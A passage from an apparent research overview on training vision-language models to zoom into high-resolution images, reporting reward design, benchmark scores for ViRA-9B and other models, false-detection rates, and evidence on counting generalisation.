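If the model always says "smartphone", all its attempts are right for the smartphone and wrong for the calculator and the remote. For each version, c equals c̄, so the signal is zero and the model gets no reward for repeating the same answer. If only some attempts identify the remote correctly, those attempts get a positive signal, which is larger when the model also tends to get the other versions right.

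At full resolution, ViRA-9B solved 63.3% of the sets, against 58.7% for a model trained without the weight w. At 1 megapixel, both models zoomed in on the right object about equally often, but ViRA-9B read it correctly more often, so the gain came from better use of the detail. A standard training method scored higher at 1 megapixel, with 50.2% against 46.9% for ViRA-9B, but used about twice as many tokens.

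The training also helped on other questions. ViRA-9B scored 63.6% on MME-RealWorld-Lite at 1 megapixel, six points more than the untrained model scored at full resolution with zooming.

Zhao and colleagues instead selected training questions that the current model answered better when given the correct crop. They updated the selection during training because a model needs to zoom less often as it improves. Their final model scored 71.5% on HR-Bench 8K without zooming and 77.3% with it. It falsely detected the target in only 2.2% of the crops that didn't contain it. Before the main training, they had trained the model on 1,000 worked examples, some of which showed how to recover from a bad crop. Without this first stage, the false detection rate rose to 96.3%.

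There is less evidence on whether training carries over to scenes with more objects than the training pictures contained. In Haputhanthri and colleagues' experiment, only the version of the model that wrote down each object's position could count beyond the ten objects in its training pictures.

Training on street scenes doesn't necessarily improve counting either, as the drop in Qwen-Drive-1.0's CountQA score showed.
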